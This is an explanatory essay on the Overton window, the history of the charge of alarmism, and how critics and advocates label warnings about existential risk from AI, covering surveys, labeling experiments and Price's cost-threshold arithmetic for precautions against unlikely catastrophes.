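# The charge of alarmism and the Overton window in debates about existential-scale risks

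## What is the Overton window, and what does it mean to call a warning alarmist?

The Overton window is the range of policies or views that people can support at a given time without seriously damaging their standing. The idea comes from American state politics in the 1990s, where it applied only to policies that politicians could support. It got its present name after 2003. Commentators now use the term for almost any opinion, including opinions about how likely a catastrophe is. An alarmist, in the ordinary sense, is someone who raises alarm needlessly.

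Both ideas come up in debates about existential-scale risks, which are risks of human extinction or of a comparably severe and permanent loss. People who warn that artificial intelligence (AI), climate change or nuclear war could do damage on that scale are often called alarmists. Their defenders often reply that extreme warnings are useful even when few people accept them, because they change which views people consider reasonable. That reply depends on a theory of how opinion changes, which has two versions that differ on the mechanism.

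### Overton's idea

Joseph Overton was working at Dow Chemical when he began volunteering as a fundraiser for the Mackinac Center for Public Policy, a free-market think tank in Midland, Michigan. He joined its staff in 1992. A few years later he wanted to explain to donors why they should fund an organisation that, as the Mackinac Center (2025) puts it, neither takes part in elections nor votes on legislation. His colleagues recalled on the Mackinac Center's podcast that he made a cardboard mock-up of a brochure with a sliding window in it, but the brochure proved too expensive to produce. He called his idea the window of political possibilities and never named it after himself.

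In the center's earliest article on the subject for general readers, Nathan Russell (2006) compared the range of policies on an issue to a yardstick standing on end. The most extreme policies are at the two ends, and only one stretch of the stick, the window, is politically possible at any time. Overton's usual example was schooling in Michigan. In the 1980s a politician there could propose small changes to the rules on home schooling but could not seriously consider charter schools, which are publicly funded and independently run. Both edges of the window had moved by 2006, when charter schools were well established and a politician who wanted new restrictions on home schooling was taking a risk.

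Overton died in a plane crash in June 2003. Joseph Lehman, his colleague and later the center's president, built a presentation around the idea, and he and others at the center named it after Overton. Lehman (2009) reports giving the talk dozens of times to hundreds of people, mostly from think tanks, many of whom later blogged about it. According to The New Republic, Overton himself never wrote the idea down, so what people call the original theory is Lehman's and the center's account of it.

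The Overton window is a narrower concept than most people who use the term suppose. It concerns policies, and *'The Overton Window'* (Lehman, 2010) defines a policy as inside the window if officeholders believe they can support it and survive the next election. Politicians mostly follow the window, and Lehman considers leaders who can shift it by themselves rare. The window moves mainly when social norms change, since in his account policy change follows political change, which follows social change. He gives the example of Prohibition, when a social movement was strong enough to get alcohol banned in the United States but too weak to sustain the ban.

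The test is inexact. Lehman concedes in The Daily Wire's *The Overton Window* that the position of the edges is a judgement call, and that the window lends "a slight appearance of precision" to what might otherwise look like a guess. It can also be hard to tell afterwards whether the theory was right. In 2010 Lehman wrote that the autumn elections would show whether supporters of the federal health care bill would suffer "Overton's Revenge", his name for the penalty for overshooting the window. The Democrats lost the House of Representatives that November, but the law survived. They could have voted outside the window and been punished for it, or they could have moved the window. The window can also move quickly. Lehman says that the COVID-19 pandemic made the public accept closures and travel bans that it would have refused a few weeks earlier.

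### The popular version

In 2006 Joshua Treviño, who worked at another free-market think tank, wrote a blog post listing the steps by which an idea becomes legitimate: unthinkable, radical, acceptable, sensible, popular, policy. Many writers now credit this list to Overton, but it doesn't appear in Russell's essay or in Lehman's articles of 2009 and 2010. That May, a pseudonymous author at Daily Kos, a left-wing American site, reprinted much of the post and argued that Democrats could win policy debates by taking extreme positions, which would shift the centre towards them. Republicans, the author wrote, willingly accept criticism for a radical proposal because "whatever used to be radical within this context becomes moderate by comparison". Treviño replied that the author had got it "pretty much right".

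The idea reached a much larger audience through Glenn Beck's thriller *The Overton Window* (2010), which sold 329,000 copies in its first six months. One of its characters explains that his side puts "a false extreme at both ends" so that the choices in the middle look moderate. This version relies on a contrast effect, in which the position its sponsors really want looks more moderate next to a more extreme one, even if nobody finds the extreme one convincing.

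Lehman objects to this use of the term. The headline of his Daily Wire article calls the window the most misunderstood concept in politics, and he insists that shifting it "always involves persuading the people" to prefer a new policy, or at least to accept it. In an interview quoted by Matthew Yglesias in Slow Boring's *The myth of the Overton Window*, Lehman complains that journalists and pundits treat the window as a tool for manipulation, which he compares to saying that gravity is for dropping pianos on people's heads. The complaint is a little self-serving, because the Mackinac Center says openly that it uses the window to promote its own policies. Both camps want to move the window but disagree about how it moves. In Lehman's account people come to see a policy as good, or at least tolerable, whereas in the popular account they merely compare it with something worse.

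Yglesias calls the popular account a "mutant" of the original, but he does not deny that a proposal can look more moderate beside a more radical one. Joe Biden's 2020 health care platform would have looked aggressively liberal in 2012, he writes, but it looked rather moderate after Bernie Sanders had campaigned for single-payer insurance, in which the government insures everyone. Yglesias thinks this helped because single-payer was a reasonable idea to begin with. In his view, activists who called for abolishing the police had the opposite effect, making police reform a subject that Democratic leaders wanted to avoid instead of making milder reforms look moderate. That would be an assimilation effect, in which a position looks more extreme because people group it with an extreme one. These are a columnist's readings of events that had many causes, but the political scientist Gabor Simonovits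 has tested the contrast effect experimentally.

### From policies to probabilities

The term soon came to be applied to more than policies. *How Trump and Sanders broke the Overton window*, in The Christian Science Monitor, uses it for the acceptable range of public discourse. *POW* (2025), a study of the political positions that 28 language models are willing to express, applies it to ideas that are socially acceptable to voice. The Mackinac Center has collected examples from reviews of hardcore bands and men's footwear. Most of this broader use is harmless, but it matters when the term is applied to a factual claim, such as the claim that there is a ten per cent chance of AI causing human extinction this century.

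Probability estimates, like tax rates, can be ordered along a scale, and only part of that scale is respectable at any given time. But a tax rate can only be popular or wise, not true, while evidence can support one probability estimate over another regardless of which is respectable. Whether a view about a danger is respectable therefore doesn't settle whether it is true. The Mackinac Center comes close to acknowledging this when it lists the false belief that inspectors would find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq among the things that built support for the war.

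In *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, the philosopher Huw Price (2022), a co-founder of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, collects several examples from science. Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed power from the atom as "moonshine". By Price's account, Leo Szilard worked out the principle of the chain reaction a day later. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren were ridiculed for claiming that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers, and later won a Nobel prize for the discovery. Price calls the underlying problem a reputation trap, in which a subject becomes so disreputable that any scientist who approaches it with an open mind risks their own reputation. His main case is cold fusion, the claimed production of nuclear energy at or near room temperature, which most physicists reject.

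Price also admits that far more fringe proposals have failed than succeeded. A claim's low standing is therefore some evidence against it. That evidence is weaker when concerns about reputation have kept people from investigating the claim, and Price worries that wrongly dismissing a warning of catastrophe could do far more harm than a delay in treating ulcers.

A compromise between two policies has the advantage that more people may be able to accept it. When the Overton window is applied to probabilities, the middle position loses this advantage. Looking moderate does not make an estimate halfway between 1 per cent and 90 per cent more likely to be right.

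The other concerns honesty. A scientist who believes that the risk of extinction is 5 per cent, but says 50 so that 5 will sound moderate, has told the public something false. A union that asks for a ten per cent raise in the hope of getting five has not deceived anyone, because everyone in the negotiation knows it is bargaining. An honest speaker can use the popular theory to justify only a warning that he or she believes, or high-end framing, which means presenting a risk by its worst plausible outcome or by estimates at the top of the expert range. High-end framing can be accurate in every sentence and still give an audience a lopsided picture, and it is the approach most often called alarmist.

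### What the charge contains

The word "alarmist" came out of the British quarrel over the French Revolution. Merriam-Webster's *alarmist* dates the noun to 1792. In February 1793 a group of Whig members of Parliament, horrified by events in France, broke with their leader, Charles James Fox, who sympathised with the Revolution. *‘The sect of Alarmists’* (Orchin, 2025) recounts that their reluctant head, William Windham, complained of having to lead a party nicknamed "the sect of Alarmists". The entry *Alarmists* in Charles Pigott's satirical *Political Dictionary* of 1795 describes such men as "miserable politicians" who feared for themselves and had joined a "conspiracy of courts against the interests of humanity". The group gained power despite the nickname. Only 21 members attended its first meeting, but by July 1794 over half of Fox's party had joined and Windham was Secretary at War.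 The execution of the French king and the war with France had surely done more to win support than the Alarmists' own speeches.

By the nineteenth century the word had lost its tie to France. The World English Historical Dictionary, which reproduces James Murray's *New English Dictionary* of 1888–1928, defines an alarmist as "one addicted to raising alarms", and hence someone who does so needlessly or on very slight grounds. Its examples include the clergyman and wit Sydney Smith in 1802 and the politician Richard Cobden, who spoke in 1849 of "wicked alarmists and panic-mongers". The noun "alarmism" appears in *The Times* in 1838. The Century Dictionary, quoted on Wordnik, adds the habit of "exaggerating bad news or prophesying calamities", and Collins, quoted on Dictionary.com, has a separate sense for a person who is easily alarmed.

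Bad evidence, exaggeration, a nervous temperament and wickedness are quite different faults, and one word covers them all. The charge of alarmism, as the term is used from here on, is the accusation that a warning overstates the probability, size or nearness of a danger, often with a suggestion of bad motive. Suppose that someone says, "AI could well kill everyone within twenty years." A critic who calls this alarmist might have any of the following in mind:

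- Probability: "The chance of that is nearer one in ten thousand than one in ten."
- Severity: "AI may put millions of people out of work, but it will not kill everyone."
- Timing: "Perhaps in two hundred years, but not in twenty."
- Tone: "Even if you are right, talking like that only makes people panic or give up."
- Motive: "You say this because frightened people give you money."

Evidence about AI bears on probability, severity and timing. Tone concerns how the words affect listeners, so a critic can object to it while accepting every number in the warning. A bad motive, even a proven one, does not change the size of the danger. Pigott writes almost entirely about motive in his entry, and says almost nothing about whether the Revolution threatened Britain. "Needlessly", the most common adverb in the dictionary definitions, is similarly ambiguous, because alarm can be needless when there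 is no danger or when nobody can do anything about the danger.

### Four things that can move

The claim that a warning "shifted the Overton window" is just as ambiguous. It can refer to any of four changes, each of which needs to be measured differently.

The meaning closest to Lehman's is the range of views people can express without penalty, where the penalty can be loss of reputation as well as loss of office. In remarks reported by The Christian Science Monitor, the writer Clay Shirky said that in politics the window limits what politicians will express in public, which he distinguished from public opinion. Researchers can measure the window in this sense by asking people how far they would trust, hire or vote for someone who holds a given view, or by asking experts the same question once anonymously and once under their own names. The gap between the experts' two sets of answers indicates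 how large the penalty for candour is.

*Strategies for preventing and reversing polarized online discourse* (Klingborg, Mavor and Stewart, 2026) builds this notion into a computer simulation of 100 people arguing online, in which anyone who voices an attitude outside a fixed range is penalized. Ranges of medium width tended to produce consensus, while narrow ones tended to produce two hostile clusters that drifted outside the permitted range. A simulation is weak evidence about real people, but this result is a reason not to assume that attitudes follow the limits on speech.

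The Daily Kos author had in mind a change in which position people perceive as central. The natural way to study this is with an experiment. Researchers show one group a proposal on its own and another group the same proposal beside a more extreme one, then ask both how moderate the proposal seems. A difference in the ratings doesn't necessarily mean that anyone likes the proposal better.

Measuring what people privately believe requires anonymous surveys, repeated over time with the same wording, that ask for a probability or for support of a specific measure. Salience, meaning how high an issue ranks among the problems people think about, can rise while beliefs stay the same, so it needs its own question. People may also already hold a view while each wrongly thinks that few others do, which is called pluralistic ignorance. A public warning could then make them more willing to speak without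 changing anyone's mind. Asking respondents what they think other people believe would help detect this.

Government action is the easiest of the four to observe, since laws, budgets and treaties have dates and texts. But it is the hardest to trace to a warning, because elections, lobbying, accidents and wars also affect it.

One of these can shift while the others stay put or shift in the opposite direction. If Yglesias is right, activists made it acceptable to call for abolishing the police but made reform less likely. He also notes that by 2003 many people would happily endorse same-sex marriage, though it was still not electorally viable. Michigan, Overton's own state, adopted a right-to-work law, which bars contracts that oblige employees to pay a union, and a Democratic legislature repealed it in 2023. Lehman, who campaigned for the law, says that polls still show the public on his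 side. If so, government policy changed and then changed back while private opinion stayed roughly the same.

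## Who is called alarmist in the AI debate, and does the label change what listeners think?

The word "alarmist" entered the AI debate soon after 2014, when the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of machines that far surpass human intelligence, and the entrepreneur Elon Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat". The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that campaigns for new technology, responded in December 2015 by nominating "alarmists" who predicted an AI apocalypse for its annual Luddite Award, a mock prize named after the English workers who smashed textile machines in the 1810s (ITIF 2015). Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking were among these alarmists. The other nominees included campaigners against autonomous weapons and states that had banned red-light cameras. A month later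 ITIF (2016) announced that the alarmists had won with 27 per cent of a public vote.

Robert Atkinson, the foundation's president, did not think Musk or Hawking was really a Luddite, and called them pioneers of science and technology. He objected that "sci-fi doomsday scenarios" would frighten policymakers and the public, which would weaken support for research. His complaint was about tone and its effects, and the announcement does not estimate the risk. Atkinson also found it ironic that hardly anyone invested as much in AI research as Musk did. ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those “Luddite” Awards* called the whole award exercise dumb. Critics have continued to apply such labels to people who build AI.

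In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, asked fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when they expected superintelligence. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that, of the 80 who replied, none expected it within 10 years, 7.5 per cent expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent expected it in more than 25 years, and 25 per cent thought it would never happen. Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and concluded that few experts believed AI was a threat to humanity. In his article he complained of "doom-and-gloom predictions" and quoted an anonymous colleague who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump.

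The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied to Etzioni in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked about timing but drawn a conclusion about danger. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" and was still worried. Bostrom had asked the 100 most-cited AI researchers about danger, and more than half of those who answered saw at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". Dafoe and Russell were right about Etzioni's survey, but their own figure doesn't isolate existential risk, because it also counts outcomes that are merely bad. Etzioni apologised for repeating the comparison with Trump but did not give up his conclusion.

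### From "doomer" to "hoax"

After the success of ChatGPT, journalists and investors began using the word "doomer". In the strict sense, a doomer is someone who thinks that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and the name is mostly pejorative. It was in headlines by about November 2023, when TheWrap's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* said that doomers might have reached their conclusions in good faith but warned that others were exploiting them. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm has put billions of dollars into AI companies, called doomers "a cult", according to Fortune (2024).

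American officials adopted the same language in 2025. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that February that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future, and suggested that companies asking for regulation might want to crush their competitors. David Sacks, a technology investor and podcaster who became President Trump's AI adviser, used the word "doomer" most persistently. Fortune's *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate* (2025) reports that he took a public position in that debate in August. By November he was attributing Americans' dislike of AI to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" backed by a billion dollars, a theory that Roytburg (2025) described with some irony in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*. Bove (2026) reports that Sacks warned in January 2026 that such pessimism could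 make America lose the AI race.

A few months later the administration partly changed its mind. Anthropic's model Mythos was so good at finding ways to break into computer systems that officials considered it a national security risk. They began to discuss reviewing powerful models before release, a Biden-era idea that some of them had mocked. Platformer remarked that the doomer industrial complex now included several federal agencies. Platformer's author is engaged to an Anthropic employee.

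The mockery returned in a harsher form in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the decade ends. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports that the post passed 150 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported Coxon and put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent. The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, dismissed all this as a "doom loop".

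Trump went further on 14 September, when he called the warnings part of a "sick conspiracy" and classed them with climate change and the investigation of his links with Russia as hoaxes (Basu, 2026, *I am the Hoax Buster*). Sacks and his fellow podcasters had already suggested that the outcry was a "psyop", a coordinated psychological operation, tied to the coming elections and to competition from open-source AI. Sacks told CBS News that the fears were "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He then suggested that someone had orchestrated Coxon's resignation (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*).

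Atkinson had accused eminent people of doing harm with careless talk. Alleging a hoax is different, because a hoax requires someone who knows that the story is false. In ten years, critics had gone from objecting to the tone of the warnings to questioning the motives behind them. Meanwhile, the people giving the warnings had become more senior and closer to the technology.

### Who accepts the labels

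Hardly anyone in this record accepts "doomer" without reservation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in July 2025 that he got "very angry" when people called him one. Fortune (2025) reports that he connected both his hopes for AI and his warnings with the death of his father. The people who called him a doomer meant someone who "wants to slow things down", a much milder position than expecting extinction. Fourteen months later, Amodei was among the executives urging a slowdown. Bove's definition is milder still and covers anyone who thinks unconstrained AI will end up doing more harm than good. With a definition that wide, a critic who refutes the most extreme doomer can appear to have answered everyone else the term covers.

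Even sympathetic writers use the word "doomer". Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, which introduces a set of interviews with Stuart Russell, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and others, opens by remarking that it is a weird time to be a doomer. Most of these people first called themselves "AI safety" advocates. Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* says that they lost exclusive use of that name when groups with smaller concerns than extinction took it over. A neutral name for people who worry specifically about extinction has been hard to find since, which may be one reason why even their friends use the insult.

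Academic writers still use the word "alarmist". Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found bold claims that often lacked support, along with little attention to politics, infrastructure or the power of large companies. They describe the framing of a Californian bill on catastrophic risk, which the governor vetoed, as "alarmist", and they hold several famous men, including Bostrom, Musk and Andreessen, responsible for alarmist claims about what AI can do. The word's meaning is unclear if it fits both Bostrom and Andreessen, who called people like Bostrom a cult. The best defence is that Andreessen also makes very large claims for AI, and that Bareis and colleagues object to large claims of either kind.

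The other side has labels too. Fortune called Andreessen an AI "boomer" in 2024. "Accelerationist" is more common, and unlike "doomer," it is a label people choose for themselves. Someone who wants faster progress can adopt it, but nobody wants doom, so "doomer" makes a forecast sound like a preference. In The Singju Post's transcript of his 2025 interview, Amodei mentions those "who call themselves optimists or accelerationists" and claims to describe the benefits of AI better than they do. Basu (2026), in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, uses the word as a plain description of the president's policy.

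### Is talk of extinction a form of advertising?

Much recent criticism of the warnings comes from writers who have no sympathy with Trump or Andreessen. These writers often distrust the warnings because they are good for business. A company that says its product might end the world also implies that the product is very powerful. Critics made this point in 2023, when more than 350 researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning* reported the suspicion that the statement was more of the same hype.

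In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, argues that executives cast themselves as "humanity's reluctant guardians" by warning of catastrophe, and that investors stop asking about profits when a company claims to be building the last invention anyone will need. His best evidence is the upheaval at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in November 2023. The board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, over doubts about his candour. Employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the company's main funder, offered to hire them. Altman returned, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him left the board. O'Sullivan concludes that it was never about saving humanity. The episode certainly shows that a board with a public-spirited mission could not restrain a company with that much money at stake, but it reveals little about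 what Altman or his employees believed about extinction.

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball accuses the AI industry of spending years cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and says the men now seem to believe it themselves. He wants journalists to challenge the framing rather than the probabilities. But whether Hubinger's 10 per cent estimate is roughly right or badly wrong doesn't depend on the culture that produced it, and critics eventually have to say which they think it is.

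The history does not support Ball's suggestion that the industry imposed the story. When the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang traced the worry to Silicon Valley, Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) replied that the tech community became interested late. Bostrom and the independent theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the idea, and philosophers and scientists endorsed it before the tycoons did. Dafoe and Stuart Russell trace it further back, to Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good. O'Sullivan's own account starts with mathematicians of the 1950s and 1960s, who had no AI company to promote. His claim that wealthy donors and executives later spread the idea is stronger.

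Coxon's resignation counts against the stronger form of the accusation, that the companies' staff do not mean what they say. He told Axios that he had left two months before his shares in Anthropic would have vested, and so had nothing to gain from raising its value. "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote in posts quoted by The Washington Times (2026), adding that senior people used milder language in public than in private. AI stocks fell over the following days. Giving up the money is good evidence that Coxon was sincere, though he also gained a very large audience and could still be wrong about the risks.

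The weaker form of the charge, that a warning can be honest and also profitable, is harder to dismiss. When Amodei published a long essay on the dangers of AI in January 2026, Fortune (2026) called it as much a marketing message as a call to action, but did not call him insincere. Anthropic's precautions against catastrophe also make its models more reliable and easier to control, which corporate customers pay for.

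Critics also disagree about how the companies supposedly benefit from fearmongering. Sacks describes it as a strategy of "regulatory capture", in which large firms obtain rules that keep small rivals out. O'Sullivan thinks the same talk helps them escape rules. Both could be partly right if the companies want strict controls on powerful future models and few on their present business. Lobbying records might settle that, but neither man cites any.

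### Distraction from present harms

Critics can complain that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI does now without accusing anyone of insincerity. *Nature* made this complaint in a 2023 editorial, and Lennard (2026) renewed it in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, a week after Coxon resigned. She says it hardly matters what the executives believe, because talk of existential risk is "a highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with known harms. She also finds the timing suspicious, since opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. However, Coxon chose the date of his own resignation, and several of his supporters were employees rather than executives.

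The advocacy group AlgorithmWatch makes a more careful argument in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025). It accepts that long-term risks are real but objects to setting priorities by multiplying the probability of extinction by the number of people who might ever live, because the result will exceed any present injustice even if the probability is one per cent or less. It adds that a focus on extinction does not threaten companies' profits, since they are safe if AI stays controllable and will not matter if humanity dies out. It also describes a neglected route to catastrophe, in which human rights violations weaken democracy until societies can no longer cooperate against any great danger.

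The arithmetical objection is sound against arguments that multiply tiny probabilities by enormous populations. It has little force against Hubinger, because a 10 per cent chance that everyone now alive will die within ten years would be urgent even to someone who ignored future generations. A critic who rejects that conclusion has to dispute the 10 per cent. The claim about costs is also doubtful by now, since several of the people issuing these warnings want a slowdown or a pause, which would cost AI companies a great deal.

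In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Torben Swoboda and six co-authors (2025) set out the distraction argument in two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects: more hype and investment, policy debates dominated by executives, corporate messages about the future, and politicians who legislate for the future. The second is that if it has those effects, it distracts from present harms. For each effect, they asked whether it exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

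Swoboda and colleagues found little support for any stage of the argument that warnings about existential risk distract people from other AI harms. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear. Executives dominate policy debates in many industries, including tobacco and energy, where companies played down the dangers. In California, the governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed the one on catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs remain, since cleaning biased training data may do nothing to prevent extinction. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. It is also easier to show that nobody has demonstrated a causal link than to show that none exists. Survey experiments can test directly whether the public becomes distracted.

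Both sides of this dispute cite President Biden's executive order on AI. O'Sullivan notes that its strongest duties fell on developers of very large models, and Swoboda and colleagues note that it also dealt with bias, fraud and job losses. On the first day of his second term, Trump revoked the whole order, including its measures on both present and future harms.

### The comparison with religion

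Other critics also compare warnings about AI to religion, in more literary terms than Andreessen's "cult". Lennard finds "theological overtones" in the story that we are approaching a threshold with either destruction or salvation beyond it. O'Sullivan compares the early writing on superintelligence to medieval theology, "brilliant and intricate" but out of touch with how AI was developing. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) refers to a "prophesied extinction event" and borrows the historian David Brock's phrase "wishful worries", meaning problems it would be nice to have.

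As an argument this proves little. Warnings about nuclear war also describe a threshold and the end of the world, and nuclear weapons are real. Slate Star Codex made fun of reasoning by resemblance in its reply to Chiang, calling his comparison bad kabbalah. There is a serious objection inside O'Sullivan's version, however, which is that the early theorists preferred thought experiments to data and that forecasts of human-level AI have kept receding since the middle of the last century. A doctrine that no observation could count against would deserve the comparison. That was a fairer description of the field in 2014 than it is in 2026, when officials have changed policy because of what a particular model could do to computer systems. Extinction itself is still a matter of inference. (O'Sullivan grants that the early theorists clarified questions of control that later proved useful.)

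A critic doesn't need any of these arguments. The AI researcher Gary Marcus, for example, told Business Insider in September 2026 that he took cyberattacks and disinformation seriously but knew of no realistic scenario for killing everyone. That is a claim about severity, which an opponent can answer by describing such a scenario.

### Scepticism as a political tool

Dismissing a warning can serve somebody's interests, as can issuing one. *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool* (Baum, 2018) examined this use of dismissal when superintelligence was still an obscure subject. Seth Baum directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which studies such dangers, so he has an interest of his own. He judged that most scepticism about superintelligence was honest intellectual debate, but he expected some people to come to use it for other ends, as tobacco companies had used doubts about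 the link between smoking and cancer. AI companies would have a profit motive to play down the danger and avoid regulation. He thought the tactic would probably work because the subject is so uncertain and there are many honest sceptics.

Events have only partly matched what Baum expected. Investors and officials who oppose regulation call the danger a hoax. But he expected large companies to belittle the risk, and in September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were asking for a slowdown. Also, people's motives for doubting the risk are no better as evidence of whether it is real than people's motives for warning about it.

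### What a discrediting label does to listeners

Calling people alarmist is presumably meant to make others take their warnings less seriously. Psychologists have tested whether a similar label, "conspiracy theory", has that effect. Michael Wood's *Some Dare Call It Conspiracy* (2016) reports two online experiments. In one, 150 people judged how likely a list of historical and speculative claims was to be true. Calling the claims "conspiracy theories" rather than "ideas" did not make them seem less likely. In the other, 802 people read an invented news article about a political scandal. Those who read of "conspiracy theories" believed the accusations about as much as those who read of "corruption allegations".

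Wood had expected the label to reduce belief. To explain why it didn't, he suggested that films and television have made conspiracy theories somewhat glamorous, or that people now use the term for ordinary suspicions. Karen Douglas, Jan-Willem van Prooijen and Robbie Sutton (2022) later proposed that people mostly call a story a conspiracy theory because they already disbelieve it, rather than disbelieving it because of the label. If "doomer" works similarly, the people who use it were mostly unconvinced already.

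Accusations of bad motive seem to sway listeners more than bare labels do. In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims promoted by scientists*, Ralph Barnes and colleagues (2018) presented scientific claims to 439 students and, in a second experiment, to 199 other adults. Each claim came with an attack on the evidence, an attack on the scientist, or both. Some attacks on the scientist lowered confidence in the claim about as much as attacks on the evidence did, and an alleged conflict of interest was about as damaging as alleged fraud. This suggests that "they say it to raise their share price" should hurt a warning more than "doomer" does, and that Lennard's and Ball's readers may come away more doubtful than Andreessen's.

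None of these experiments used the words "alarmist", "doomer" or "fearmongering", and their results may not apply to the AI debate. Participants saw a label once, whereas newspaper readers have seen "doomer" for years. "Conspiracy theory" describes a claim, while "doomer" describes a person and hints at a gloomy temperament. Participants did not know the scientists in the study by Barnes and colleagues, but Hinton has a Nobel prize and Amodei has a well-known company, which could make an accusation of self-interest more or less believable.

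The person who applies a label may influence listeners more than the label itself. When Trump calls the danger a hoax, his supporters learn his political position as well as his view of the evidence, and many people take their opinions on unfamiliar subjects from their party. An experiment would have to vary the label and the speaker independently to separate their effects. Republicans were divided even in September 2026, when Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell".

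## When is the charge of alarmism fair?

The charge of alarmism is fair when a warning overstates a danger, but a warning can describe an unlikely danger without overstating it. This distinction is central to a dispute that began in June 2023, when the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) calls such dismissiveness "little short of reckless". He appeals to the risk-management principle that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

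### A low bar for large dangers

Price argues that the editors could not have had the expertise to dismiss the danger of AI as confidently as they did, when scientists of Stuart Russell's standing take it seriously. He takes no side on how dangerous AI is. He borrows a comparison from the philosopher Heather Douglas: emergency room doctors accept many false alarms about heart attacks because missing one can kill the patient, while criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. In both cases, the burden of proof depends on which error is worse. Price concludes that dismissing a possible extinction requires a much stronger case than investigating it.

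His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Roger Boisjoly and other engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals in the booster rockets, had argued for hours that freezing weather made the launch too dangerous. A NASA manager asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers. NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission of inquiry, found that NASA's engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. NASA lost two shuttles in the programme's 135 missions. An engineer who had warned of a 1 per cent chance of disaster before every launch would have been about right, even though 133 of those missions ended without one.

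Price gives his rule in words, but it has a simple mathematical form. Let *p* be the probability of a disaster if nobody takes precautions, *L* the loss it would cause, *C* the cost of a precaution, and *e* the share of the loss that the precaution would avert. On average the precaution saves *p* × *e* × *L*, so it is worth taking when

*p* > *C* / (*eL*)

Suppose that a flood would do £1 billion of damage to a town, and that a £40 million barrier would prevent 80 per cent of it. The threshold for building the barrier is a 40 / (0.8 × 1,000), or 5 per cent, chance of such a flood during the barrier's lifetime. If the chance is 10 per cent, the town should build it, although it will probably never need it.

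Extinction would be an enormous loss even counting only people now alive. Eight billion lives at $1 million each, much less than American regulators assume, come to $8,000 trillion. A $1 trillion research programme that removed a tenth of the risk would be worth its cost if the chance of extinction were above 1 in 800. A $10 trillion slowdown that removed only a hundredth of the risk would be worth it only if the chance were above 12.5 per cent. On these invented figures, someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent should support the research and oppose the slowdown. So a critic can accept a warner's probability but reject the proposed policy because it costs too much or achieves too little. Calling the warner an alarmist then obscures the fact that they disagree about policy.

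Price's own benchmark is commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, and he offers that figure as a very crude upper limit on the risk humanity should accept from AI. This is a reasonable standard for deciding whether to investigate a danger, since investigation is cheap, but it does not justify every expensive precaution. If the risk were 1 in 10 million, removing a tenth of it would be worth at most $80 million by the arithmetic above.

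People should act at a lower probability when the possible loss is larger, but the size of a loss doesn't make it more probable. Even professionals seem to mix up severity and probability. *Severity influences categorical likelihood communications* tested whether weather forecasters in Southeast Asia would put severe impacts in a higher likelihood category than minor impacts with the same probability, and found that severity influenced their choice. The motive is honourable, because people may die if a forecaster plays down a typhoon. Still, a forecaster who says "likely" and means "unlikely but terrible" has overstated the probability, and the charge of alarmism is fair even if the advice to take shelter was right.

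### Pascal's mugging

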